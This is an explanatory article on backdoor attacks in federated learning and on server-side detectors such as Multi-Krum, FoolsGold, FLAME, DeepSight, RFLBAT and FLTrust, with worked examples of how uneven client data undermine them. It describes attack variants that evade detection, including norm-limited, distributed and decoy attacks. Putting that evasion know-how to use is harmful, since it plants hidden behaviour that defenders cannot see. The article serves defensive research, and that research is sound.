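# Detecting backdoors in federated learning: passive and proactive defences when client data differ

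## What is a backdoor in federated learning, and what can the server see?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. A central server sends the model to participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the result, and the server merges the results into a new version. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google for data such as photographs and typed messages, which are useful for training but too private or too large to collect. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google has since used it for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, the bank WeBank for predicting credit risk, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies for drug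 discovery.

Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check what a client trained on. An attacker who controls a client can therefore return a model with a malicious change, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the finished model misclassify inputs carrying a particular mark while handling all other inputs normally. Since 2018 researchers have proposed many ways for the server to identify the clients responsible. How well these work depends heavily on how much the honest clients' data differ from one another.

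### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds, often a thousand or more. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, a round has four steps.

1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them the current global model, which is a long list of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).
2. Each client trains its copy for a few passes over its own data. It takes a small batch of examples at a time and nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch.
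3. Each client returns the trained model or, what amounts to the same thing, its update: the difference between the model it returns and the global model it received.
4. The server averages the updates, weighting each client by its number of training examples, and adds the average to the global model.

In symbols, with $w_t$ for the global model in round $t$, $S_t$ for the chosen clients, $n_k$ for the number of examples on client $k$ and $\Delta w_t^k$ for that client's update:

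$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta w_t^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Some versions multiply the average by a further constant, the server's learning rate, and some give every client the same weight whatever its size.

Take a single parameter that stands at 0.50 when the round begins, and ten clients with 5,000 examples between them.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
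|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.04 | +0.10 | +0.0040 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.0030 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.08 | +0.05 | +0.0040 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.08 | +0.10 | +0.0080 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |
| 6 | 500 | 0.10 | +0.08 | +0.0080 |
| 7 | 600 | 0.12 | +0.05 | +0.0060 |
| 8 | 600 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.0024 |
| 9 | 700 | 0.14 | +0.03 | +0.0042 |
| 10 | 800 | 0.16 | +0.07 | +0.0112 |

The last column adds up to 0.04, so the parameter moves to 0.54. The server does the same sum for every other parameter, and even a small image network has over a million parameters. Client 5 holds a tenth of the examples, so only a tenth of any change it sends reaches the global model. An attacker who controls only that client has to account for this dilution.

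Averaging networks parameter by parameter does not always give a working network. McMahan and colleagues tried it with two digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. The broadcast at the start of each round supplies that common starting point. It also makes the returned models comparable parameter by parameter, which many detectors rely on.

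### Backdoors, triggers and target labels

*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), defines the trigger as the pattern that activates a backdoor, and the target label as the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs with the trigger. Suppose a model classifies images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The trigger might be a few bright pixels in one corner, and the target label "airplane". The backdoored model then classifies a photograph of a horse correctly, but labels the same photograph "airplane" when the bright pixels are added.

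A trigger can also be something that occurs naturally in the scene, so nobody has to alter the picture. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call this a semantic backdoor and give the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. They extend the idea to text, where a keyboard model completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose.

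Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, put the definition formally. The attacker has a target label $y_t$ and a set $X^*$ of backdoor inputs, and wants a model $f$ with $f(x) = y_t$ for every $x$ in $X^*$ and the correct answer everywhere else. The attacker's success is then the share

$$\frac{|\{x \in X^* : f(x) = y_t\}|}{|X^*|}$$

The defender cannot compute this number, because only the attacker knows $X^*$. Testing the model on ordinary images does not help either, since a well-made backdoor does not affect accuracy on them. Untargeted attacks, which ruin the model's overall accuracy, are easier to notice because such tests can reveal them. A backdoor detector therefore has to look for indirect signs.

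Findings differ on how much of a threat a few compromised clients pose. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that in a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised ones were enough for the backdoor to work half the time, while an attacker who could only tamper with training data needed 400. By contrast, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, found that the attack weakened as the share of compromised clients fell below 1%. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The difference is probably due in part to Sun and colleagues' assumption that honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. Training on those examples pulls the model back towards the right answer, which doesn't happen when only the attacker holds such inputs.

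Later attacks fall into a few families, and detection papers generally test against several of them. The simplest, usually called "vanilla", trains on a mixture of honest and triggered examples. In a scaled attack, the attacker enlarges the malicious update so that it outweighs the honest ones in the average. In a norm-limited attack, the attacker keeps the update's norm (its length as a vector) within a bound so that it passes a check on size. Durable backdoors, usually Neurotoxin or Chameleon, are meant to survive later rounds of honest training, which would erase an ordinary backdoor. In a distributed attack, several compromised clients each contribute a piece of the trigger, so no single update carries much of it. Edge-case attacks use rare but natural inputs that few honest clients hold, so the honest updates do little to counteract the backdoor.

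### What the attacker controls and what the server knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker and defender can each do, and results in this field mean little without one. The papers on the two most important proactive methods here, *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai) and *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), use nearly the same threat model.

The attacker fully controls some clients, including their data, their training and the models they return, but not the server, the averaging rule or the honest clients. The attacker can also change tactics from round to round. Papers differ on how many clients may be compromised. Andreina and colleagues assume an honest majority in each round. Li and Dai set no limit, and believe their attacker is the strongest assumed in any work on detection. The Coward experiments include settings in which 30% to 70% of clients are malicious.

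The server can read every parameter of every returned model. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, would prevent this. The server has no access to the clients' data and no information about how those data are distributed. It also has no clean in-distribution data, meaning correctly labelled examples of the kind the clients train on. It may have out-of-distribution (OOD) data, such as a public collection of handwritten characters when the task is to recognise animals and vehicles. In *Coward*, the server may also alter the global model in any way before sending it out.

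Without in-distribution data, the server cannot use most of the defences available for a suspect model outside federated learning. It would need clean examples to prune the neurons responsible for the backdoor or to retrain the model until the backdoor fades, and it would need access to the training set to filter out the poisoned examples.

Several defences relax these conditions. In *FLTrust*, the server collects a small "root" dataset by hand, trains its own model on it, and gives more weight to client updates whose direction is closer to that of its own update. Cao and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples suffice, even when 40% to 60% of clients are malicious, provided that the root data do not diverge too far from the clients' overall data. In the defence by Andreina and colleagues, a new random group of clients tests each new global model on private data and votes on whether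 to keep it. They report detection accuracy of up to 100% with a false-positive rate below 5%. Their method works without access to individual updates but requires a majority of honest voters. *CrowdGuard* (2022) also uses clients' feedback, and protects it with secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read.

How easily a server can obtain a hundred clean examples depends on the application. A company training a model on road signs could photograph some, but one training on patients' scans or private messages may well have none it can lawfully use. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), discussing federated learning on graph data in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, call it unrealistic to assume a clean validation set, as many defences do. The stricter threat model, which allows neither root data nor voting clients, is harder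 to satisfy, and results obtained under it are not directly comparable with those from defences that use either.

### How client data differ

Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same source. If a dataset were shuffled and dealt out to the clients, each would hold a fair sample of the whole. Real clients collect their own data, so one person may photograph dogs and another ships, and one may take ten times as many pictures as the other. Client datasets that differ in class mix or size are non-i.i.d., and McMahan and colleagues listed this among the defining properties of the federated setting from the start.

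Experimenters usually have an ordinary dataset and have to split it up unevenly on purpose. There are several ways to do so. The survey *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) describes, among others, cutting the data into fixed shards and an extreme split in which each client holds only one class. A few datasets come already divided, such as FEMNIST, in which each client is one person's handwriting. The commonest device is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. In the convention that *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives, the class shares of client $i$ in a task with $K$ classes are a random draw

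$$p_i \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_K$ is a list of $K$ ones. The number $\alpha$ sets the unevenness. A large $\alpha$ gives every client nearly equal shares. Below 1, as *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) notes, the draws crowd towards the extremes, and each client gets most of its data from a few dominant classes.

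With ten classes and 500 images per client, a client has an average of 50 images of each class, whatever the value of $\alpha$. The standard deviation is $500\sqrt{0.09/(10\alpha+1)}$, or about 47 images at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 75 at $\alpha = 0.3$. The counts below are invented, but their spread roughly matches the formula.

| α | Client | Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
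|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | 12 | 148 | 35 | 61 | 3 | 88 | 27 | 52 | 19 | 55 |
| 0.9 | B | 71 | 8 | 102 | 24 | 40 | 1 | 169 | 33 | 47 | 5 |
| 0.9 | C | 30 | 57 | 6 | 118 | 15 | 64 | 2 | 21 | 160 | 27 |
| 0.3 | A | 0 | 231 | 4 | 38 | 0 | 142 | 1 | 66 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.3 | B | 97 | 0 | 54 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 268 | 0 | 61 | 7 |
| 0.3 | C | 5 | 29 | 0 | 176 | 0 | 83 | 0 | 1 | 204 | 2 |

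At 0.9, every client has some images from every class. At 0.3, each of the three clients has no images from several classes, and more than half of client B's images are frogs. In many experiments, the clients also have different total numbers of images, which the table doesn't show.

The same value of $\alpha$ can describe different amounts of unevenness in different papers. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, whose method many later experimenters follow, drew the shares from $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ holds the overall class proportions. With ten equal classes, each entry of $p$ is 0.1, so their $\alpha$ is ten times the other convention's for the same data. On their scale, $\alpha = 0.9$ gives a standard deviation of 109 images, much more uneven than 0.3 in the table. Papers also differ in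 how they describe the values and which they choose. *Rethinking LoRA* describes 0.5 as severe, and *Coward* describes 0.9 as mild. Li and Dai use 0.2 by default, and *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoor attacks, uses 0.5. Without the formula, a reader can use $\alpha$ only to rank the settings within one paper by unevenness.

### Partial participation and batch normalisation

Most clients are absent from any one round. Phones take part only when they are charging and on an unmetered connection, and McMahan and colleagues found that adding more clients to a round brought diminishing returns. The server therefore trains with a random subset of clients, which is known as partial participation. Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic mobile system might have ten million clients or more and select 100 to 1,000 of them per round. Laboratory experiments usually select 10 out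 of 100. If 5 of those 100 clients are malicious, a round has no attacker about 58% of the time, one about 34% of the time, and two or more about 8% of the time, and the server does not know how many attackers are in a given round.

One technical component of the models needs explaining, because both proactive methods have to handle it with care. Many image networks, including ResNet-18, which both papers use, contain batch-normalisation layers. During training such a layer takes the values arriving from the layer before, subtracts their mean over the current batch and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a steady range. When the trained model classifies a single image there is no batch to average over, so the layer uses a running mean $\mu$ and running variance $\sigma^2$ that it accumulated during training:

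$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2}}$$

(Software adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.)

A model thus carries a record of what its recent training data looked like, as well as its trained weights. Suppose a layer receives the value 3. It outputs 1 if the running mean is 1 and the variance is 4, but 0 if different images have produced a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The network may well give a different answer even though its weights are identical. If the server trains the global model on handwritten characters and the clients then train it on animals and vehicles, the running mean and variance shift each time. A test of how well the model still classifies the characters can fail for that reason alone. In both *BackdoorIndicator* and *Coward*, the server saves the two sets of running values and swaps in the matching set before each use.

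### Four measures, and one abbreviation with two meanings

Two of the usual measures of a detector's decisions are the true positive rate (TPR), the share of malicious updates that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of benign updates that it flags. For example, 200 rounds with ten clients each, one of them an attacker, produce 200 malicious updates and 1,800 benign ones. A detector that flags 190 of the malicious updates and 180 of the benign ones has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%.

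The other two metrics describe the resulting global model. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label. Main-task accuracy is its accuracy on clean inputs. A defence should lower ASR without changing main-task accuracy. Neither metric follows directly from the detection rates, because the harm done by a missed update depends on its strength and on how long the backdoor lasts. Experimenters can measure ASR because they also play the attacker and know the trigger, but a server in actual use could not measure it because it wouldn't know the trigger.

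The two main papers use the abbreviation BA differently. Li and Dai use it for backdoor accuracy, the attack success rate, so a low BA is good. In *Coward*, Li and colleagues use it for benign accuracy, the accuracy on the main task, so a high BA is good.

### Finding the attacker or weakening everyone

A server can also defend itself without deciding who is malicious. Under norm clipping it sets a bound $M$ and shrinks any update longer than that, replacing $\Delta w$ with

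$$\frac{\Delta w}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta w \rVert / M)}$$

With $M = 3$, an update of length 2 is unchanged and one of length 12 shrinks to a quarter of its length. The server may then add a little random noise to disrupt any fine adjustments the backdoor depends on. Sun and colleagues found that a bound of 3 stopped their attack with almost no loss on the main task, in a setting where nine in ten honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds. A bound of 5 was not enough by itself, but helped once they added noise.

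Results elsewhere are more mixed. In the experiments in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a bound of 10 cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%, but on Reddit comments the same bound left three backdoors working 60% to 70% of the time. Li and Dai object that such measures only slow an attacker down, because one who takes part in many rounds or controls several clients still gets the backdoor in. Clipping and noise also apply to every client, so an honest client with unusual data, whose updates are naturally long, loses part of its contribution.

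Detection discards flagged updates and leaves accepted ones at full strength. This protects the model better when the detector is right, but if it flags an honest client, that client's work for the round is lost. The false positive rate therefore matters as much as the true positive rate. Some systems filter first, then clip and add noise to what remains, including FLAME, which is often used for comparison in this literature.

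In passive detection, the server sends out the global model without altering it and looks for returned updates that stand out from the rest. In proactive detection, the server first trains a small extra task into the global model, then judges each client by how its training affected that task.

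## How do passive detectors pick out a suspicious update?

A passive detector can use only the returned updates, each a list of a million or more numbers. The best-known rules for choosing among them are Multi-Krum, FoolsGold, FLTrust, FLAME, DeepSight and RFLBAT, which appeared between 2017 and 2022. Researchers still use them as baselines. Li and Dai compare BackdoorIndicator with all of them except FLTrust, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) is about Multi-Krum, nine years after the original paper.

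Most of these rules rely on one of two measures of how alike two updates are. Write $u_i$ for the update of client $i$. The Euclidean distance $\lVert u_i - u_j \rVert$ depends on both the direction and the length of the updates. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them:

$$\cos(u_i, u_j) = \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attacker who multiplies an update by ten moves it far from the others in Euclidean distance but leaves its cosine similarities unchanged.

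### Multi-Krum: distance to the nearest neighbours

The oldest of the rules, from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, was designed for Byzantine failures rather than backdoors. These are failures in which machines in a computing cluster crash, miscalculate or misbehave in any other way. Blanchard and colleagues proved that averaging gives no protection against even one such machine, because a machine with access to the vectors the others will send can choose its own to produce any average.

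Picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others works against one attacker but fails against two. One attacker sends an update so remote that it pulls the average of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other sends that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance. Krum avoids this by ignoring remote updates. When the server receives $n$ updates and wants to withstand up to $f$ malicious ones, Krum works as follows.

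1. For each update, compute the squared distance to every other update.
2. Add up only the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score as the result of the round and discard the rest.

In symbols, with $N_i$ for the $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours of update $i$:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

At most $f-1$ of a malicious update's neighbours can be malicious, so it must also lie close to some honest updates to get a low score. This limits how far it can shift the model.

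Krum discards every client's update but one, so Multi-Krum keeps $m$ updates and averages them. In the original version, the server picks the best update, removes it from the list, scores the rest again and repeats. Blanchard and colleagues require $n-m > 2f+2$ for this, so with ten clients and one attacker the server may keep at most five updates. They left open whether the server could score the updates once and keep the $m$ with the lowest scores. Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, now does this in *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a variant of the score that counts $n-f-1$ neighbours, the number Li and Dai also give, and shows that it tolerates any minority of attackers.

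Krum's guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the server must know an upper limit $f$ on the number of attackers among the $n$ clients, and $2f+2<n$ must hold, which allows three attackers among ten clients. Second, the honest updates must all be independent, noisy estimates of the same true gradient (the direction that training on everyone's data would take). Third, the noise must be small. With ten clients and one attacker, the formula in the proof requires the root-mean-square deviation of an honest update from the true gradient to be less than about 21% of that gradient's length. Differences between clients' data can easily violate the last two assumptions.

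### FoolsGold: updates that agree too often

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) considers an attacker who joins under many identities, known as sybils. A limit on the number of attackers gives little protection when one attacker can easily create new identities. In a demonstration, ten honest clients trained a digit classifier, each holding images of only one digit. Adding one sybil with images of 1 labelled as 7 made the model misread 35.9% of the 1s as 7s. Two sybils raised this to 96.2%, because they outnumbered the only honest client with correctly labelled 1s.

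Sybils share an aim, so their updates should resemble each other more than those of honest clients whose data differ. A single round is too noisy to show this, because each client trains on small random batches. FoolsGold therefore adds up each client's updates over all rounds to get a history $H_i$, in which the noise tends to cancel and a common aim accumulates. It then finds each client's closest match and lowers the client's weight accordingly:

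$$v_i = \max_{j \neq i} \cos(H_i, H_j), \qquad \text{weight}_i \propto 1 - v_i$$

The server rescales the weights so that the most distinctive client gets 1. It also reduces the penalty for honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil, and pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. When comparing clients, it gives more importance to the parameters that matter most to the model's output.

FoolsGold multiplies each update by a weight, which may be zero, but never formally rejects one. Li and Dai count a weight below 0.5 as a flag when they calculate detection rates. Fung and colleagues chose cosine similarity because an attacker can freely change an update's length but cannot change its direction without weakening the attack. They leave enlarged updates to methods that check length.

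The rule doesn't require a limit on the number of attackers, but it does require at least two. In Li and Dai's tests, where 20% to 60% of each round's clients were malicious, it flagged over 99% of malicious updates, along with 30% to 43% of honest ones. Against a single attacker on CIFAR-10, it caught between none and about three-quarters of malicious updates. Against a single attacker on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, it flagged no malicious or honest updates. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out another limit, which is that the server has to store a history for every client and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients.

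### RFLBAT and DeepSight: fewer numbers, or more telling ones

A backdoor may change relatively few of a model's parameters, and differences in the remaining million can hide it. RFLBAT and DeepSight therefore both examine something smaller than the whole update.

RFLBAT uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the columns of $P$ are the top few directions and $\bar u$ is the average update, each update shrinks to a short list of coordinates:

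$$u'_i = P^\top (u_i - \bar u)$$

The server then filters the updates twice, as Li and Dai describe. It first measures Euclidean distances between the shortened updates and removes the outliers. Next, it clusters the remaining updates with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres. It selects one cluster using cosine similarity, removes outliers from that cluster, and averages only the updates that remain.

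Detection with PCA relies on backdoored and honest updates differing along the directions of greatest variation. Li and colleagues note that the projection loses some information, and a backdoor that shows only in the discarded directions will escape detection. An attacker can also influence which directions the server keeps. The 3DFed attack submits decoy models so that PCA selects dimensions on which the backdoored updates look like the rest.

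DeepSight tries to infer what a client trained on. Its premise is that a backdoored model's training data are less varied than an honest client's, because they contain many examples with the target label. The clues come from the output layer, which has one unit (neuron) for each class. Training on many frogs changes the frog neuron's parameters more than the others. DeepSight adds up the absolute changes to the parameters of neuron $c$ to get an energy $E_c$, then normalises it:

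$$\text{NEUP}_c = \frac{E_c^2}{\sum_{k} E_k^2}$$

If training changes all ten neurons equally, each accounts for 10% of the total squared change. If one neuron changes by 5 and the other nine by 1 each, the first accounts for 74% and each of the others for 3%. DeepSight marks an update as suspicious when few neurons have a sizeable share, because this suggests that a few labels dominate the training data.

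A second measure, the division difference (DDif), compares the scores that the client's model and the global model give to each class on the same randomly generated inputs, so it requires no real data. The server clusters the updates by their NEUPs, DDifs and cosine similarities. It accepts or rejects each cluster as a whole, depending on how many of its members look benign, so whether an update is accepted also depends on the others in its cluster. Finally, the server clips the accepted updates to a maximum length. An honest client whose data is mostly from one class, such as frogs, may still look suspicious.

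### FLAME: cluster, clip, add noise

In each four-step round, *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) uses clustering to remove updates that point in an unusual direction, and clipping and noise to weaken any backdoors that get through. Nguyen and colleagues did not expect to catch every backdoored update, because an attacker can always make one resemble an honest update.

1. Compute the cosine distance, $1-\cos$, between every pair of models.
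2. Cluster the models with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and labels everything else an outlier. The smallest permitted cluster has $n/2+1$ members. Discard the outliers.
3. Set the clipping bound $S_t$ to the median length of all $n$ updates, including the discarded ones. Shrink every accepted update that is longer, then average them with equal weights.
4. Add random noise to each parameter, with standard deviation

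$$\sigma = \frac{S_t}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The settings $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, a technique for hiding the influence of individual records. Smaller values mean more noise. Equal weights prevent an attacker from gaining influence by claiming to have a huge dataset.

The key choice in FLAME is the minimum cluster size. A cluster must contain a majority of the updates, so there can be only one, and FLAME can treat any number of different backdoors as outliers. Earlier methods always split the updates into two groups and discarded the smaller, which removed honest clients even when nobody was attacking. They also failed when attackers planted several different backdoors at once, because some of the malicious updates could land in the larger group. FLAME assumes that honest clients form a majority in each round and that their models are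 similar enough to cluster.

The server needs much less noise if it clusters and clips the updates first. In a test on network traffic from household devices, with 40 malicious clients out of 100, Nguyen and colleagues found that noise alone removed the backdoor only at $\sigma = 0.10$, when accuracy on the main task had fallen to 54.2%. With clustering and clipping first, $\sigma = 0.01$ was enough and accuracy stayed at 100%. Their proof that the noise is sufficient covers only linear models, and for neural networks they rely on experiments.

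In another test, 80 of the 200 clients were malicious, and each mixed a different amount of poisoned data into its training so that no gap separated the malicious models from the honest ones. The clustering step rejected no malicious models, and on its own it left the backdoor working every time. The full method reduced the attack success rate to zero, although only 5.68% of the models it rejected were malicious. (Nguyen and colleagues call this percentage the TPR, but they divide by the number of flagged models, which gives precision.) FLAME can therefore stop a backdoor even when its detection fails, provided that the noise is strong enough for the backdoor that gets through.

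### FLTrust: a direction the server can trust

All the rules so far judge clients against each other. FLTrust instead compares every update with $u_0$, the one that the server gets from its own small, clean root dataset. Each client receives a trust score, which is zero if its update points more than 90 degrees away from the server's:

$$\tau_i = \max(0, \cos(u_i, u_0))$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of $u_0$ and takes an average weighted by trust:

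$$u = \frac{1}{\sum_i \tau_i}\sum_i \tau_i \, \frac{\lVert u_0 \rVert}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\, u_i$$

Enlarging an update doesn't increase its influence, because FLTrust disregards its length. FLTrust also doesn't need a majority of clients to be honest, since the clients don't set the reference direction.

### Five updates, opposite verdicts

To see how these rules differ, suppose the model has only two parameters and five clients return the updates A = (4, 1), B = (3, 3), C = (4, 2), D = (2, 1) and E = (−2, 3). The server is meant to withstand one attacker.

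| Pair | Squared distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 0.86 |
| A, C | 1 | 0.98 |
| A, D | 4 | 0.98 |
| A, E | 40 | −0.34 |
| B, C | 2 | 0.95 |
| B, D | 5 | 0.95 |
| B, E | 25 | 0.20 |
| C, D | 5 | 1.00 |
| C, E | 37 | −0.12 |
| D, E | 20 | −0.12 |

With $n=5$ and $f=1$, a client's Krum score is the sum of its two smallest squared distances. For A these are 1 and 4, so its score is 5. FoolsGold compares clients' accumulated updates, so we also use the five vectors as those totals. Its weight starts at $1-0.98=0.02$ for A and $1-0.20=0.80$ for E. Dividing all five weights by the largest gives the last column.

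| Update | Krum score | Closest match (cosine) | FoolsGold weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| B | 7 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| C | 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 9 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| E | 45 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Krum picks C. Multi-Krum, scoring the updates once and keeping four, selects A, B, C and D, rejects E and moves the model by (3.25, 1.75). FLAME also rejects E. Its original formula applies to whole models, which differ by much smaller angles because they all start from the same global model. Applied to these updates instead, it finds a cluster of four and one outlier. FLAME then clips B and C to the median length of 4.12, which gives an average of (3.15, 1.69) before noise. RFLBAT has no dimensions to remove here, and its first filter would also find E the most remote.

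FoolsGold does the opposite, giving almost no weight to A, B, C and D and full weight to E, so the model moves almost entirely in E's direction. C is D doubled, so their similarity is exactly 1, as it might be for two sybils if one enlarged its update.

The five vectors alone are not enough to determine which verdict is right. A to D could be honest clients with similar data, which would make E the likely attacker, or they could be four identities of one attacker, in which case Multi-Krum and FLAME have removed the only honest client. A trusted direction would resolve this. If the server's own update is (3, 1), FLTrust gives E a score of zero and the others scores between 0.89 and 1.00. If it is (0, 2), E has the highest score, 0.83, and A the lowest, 0.24.

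This conflict also appears in tests on real data. Nguyen and colleagues tested several defences against an attack that keeps its updates close to the honest ones. On Reddit comments, where each client is a different person, FoolsGold removed the backdoor completely. On CIFAR-10, where images were assigned at random and honest clients therefore resembled each other, the backdoor worked every time with FoolsGold and 81.9% of the time with no defence. Nguyen and colleagues designed a competing method, but their results fit FoolsGold's stated assumption that honest clients differ.

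### Rejection by quota

Multi-Krum keeps a fixed number of updates and therefore rejects a fixed number, whether or not anyone is attacking. This largely determines its false positive rate before it examines a single update. Suppose the server always rejects 4 updates out of 10 and one client is malicious. If the server catches the attacker, the other 3 rejected updates belong to the 9 honest clients, so the FPR is 3/9, or 33.3%. If it misses the attacker, all 4 are honest and the FPR is 4/9, or 44.4%. Over many rounds,

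$$\text{FPR} = \frac{4 - \text{TPR}}{9}$$

Li and Dai's single-attacker tests fit this description. Ten of 100 clients take part in each round, and the attacker controls one of those ten throughout the poisoning. The table compares the formula with their figures for CIFAR-10. The attacker's learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters, so a low rate keeps the malicious update close to the global model.

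| Rule | α | Attacker's learning rate | Reported TPR | FPR from the formula | Reported FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.4% | 44.4% | 44.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.2 | 0.055 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 33.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.9 | 0.055 | 24.4% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| FLAME | 0.2 | 0.025 | 1.6% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| FLAME | 0.2 | 0.040 | 38.8% | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| FLAME | 0.2 | 0.055 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 33.6% |
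| FLAME | 0.9 | 0.055 | 54.4% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

The match is close enough to conclude that both rules rejected four updates in nearly every round. For Multi-Krum, the number four is inferred from these percentages. It is plausible because four is the largest minority of ten, and therefore the most attackers that the variant with $n-f-1$ neighbours can tolerate.

FLAME can reject at most four of the ten models, because its cluster needs at least six members, but it could accept all ten. It hardly ever accepted more than six or seven, so the honest models must have been too scattered to form a larger cluster. Nguyen and colleagues introduced the minimum cluster size partly to avoid rejecting honest clients, but it did not have that effect in this setting.

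An FPR of 44% for either rule therefore adds almost no information beyond the TPR. Even if the rule always caught a single attacker, its FPR would be 33%, and in a round with no attacker the same four rejections would remove 40% of the honest updates. The rejections also give a missed attacker more influence, because each of the six remaining updates has a weight of one-sixth in the average instead of one-tenth. Li and Dai attribute to this the fact that a backdoor sometimes succeeded more often with a defence than without one. In the tests with α = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.025, the attack success rate was 78.3% with no defence, 88.1% with FLAME and 91.3% with Multi-Krum.

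With several attackers, the same ceiling leads to a higher FPR. When two, four and six of the ten clients were malicious, FLAME caught none of them and rejected 49.0%, 61.6% and 77.8% of the honest updates. That is an average of 3.9, 3.7 and 3.1 updates per round, so the FPR rose mainly because there were fewer honest clients. Only the case with six attackers breaks FLAME's assumption of an honest majority.

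DeepSight and RFLBAT have no such minimum. Across Li and Dai's main single-attacker tests on CIFAR-10, DeepSight wrongly rejected 2.5% to 11.7% of honest updates, and RFLBAT 6.1% to 15.1%. But DeepSight caught at most 10.4% of the malicious updates, and RFLBAT at most 1.2%.

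## Why do differing client data mislead passive detectors?

Multi-Krum, FLAME and RFLBAT assume that honest updates lie close together and that a malicious update lies apart from them. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this holds only when client data are i.i.d., and that nobody had systematically examined how well the defences work otherwise. When client data differ, honest updates differ too, and a malicious update can lie among them. Experiments confirm that this happens, but their results differ on how much it depends on the unevenness of the data and how much on the attacker.

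### How uneven data spread honest updates

Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 review of data heterogeneity separates two reasons why honest updates vary. The first is noise, which arises because a client trains on small random batches from a limited dataset, so training it twice would give slightly different updates. The second is that clients with different data have different objectives, because the parameters that best fit photographs of frogs are not the ones that best fit photographs of trucks. More data per client would reduce the noise but not the difference in objectives, and Krum's proof allows only for the noise.

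Write $g$ for the change that all clients' data jointly call for, $d_k$ for client $k$'s own departure from it, and $e_k$ for the noise. An honest update is then

$$u_k = g + d_k + e_k$$

and a malicious one has a further term $b$, the shift that plants the backdoor. The server sees only the sum. If it measures how far an update lies from the others, a large $d_k$ and a large $b$ give the same reading. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, make this point about both kinds of measure: honest updates come to differ in length as well as direction, so neither Euclidean distance nor cosine similarity can show where a deviation came from.

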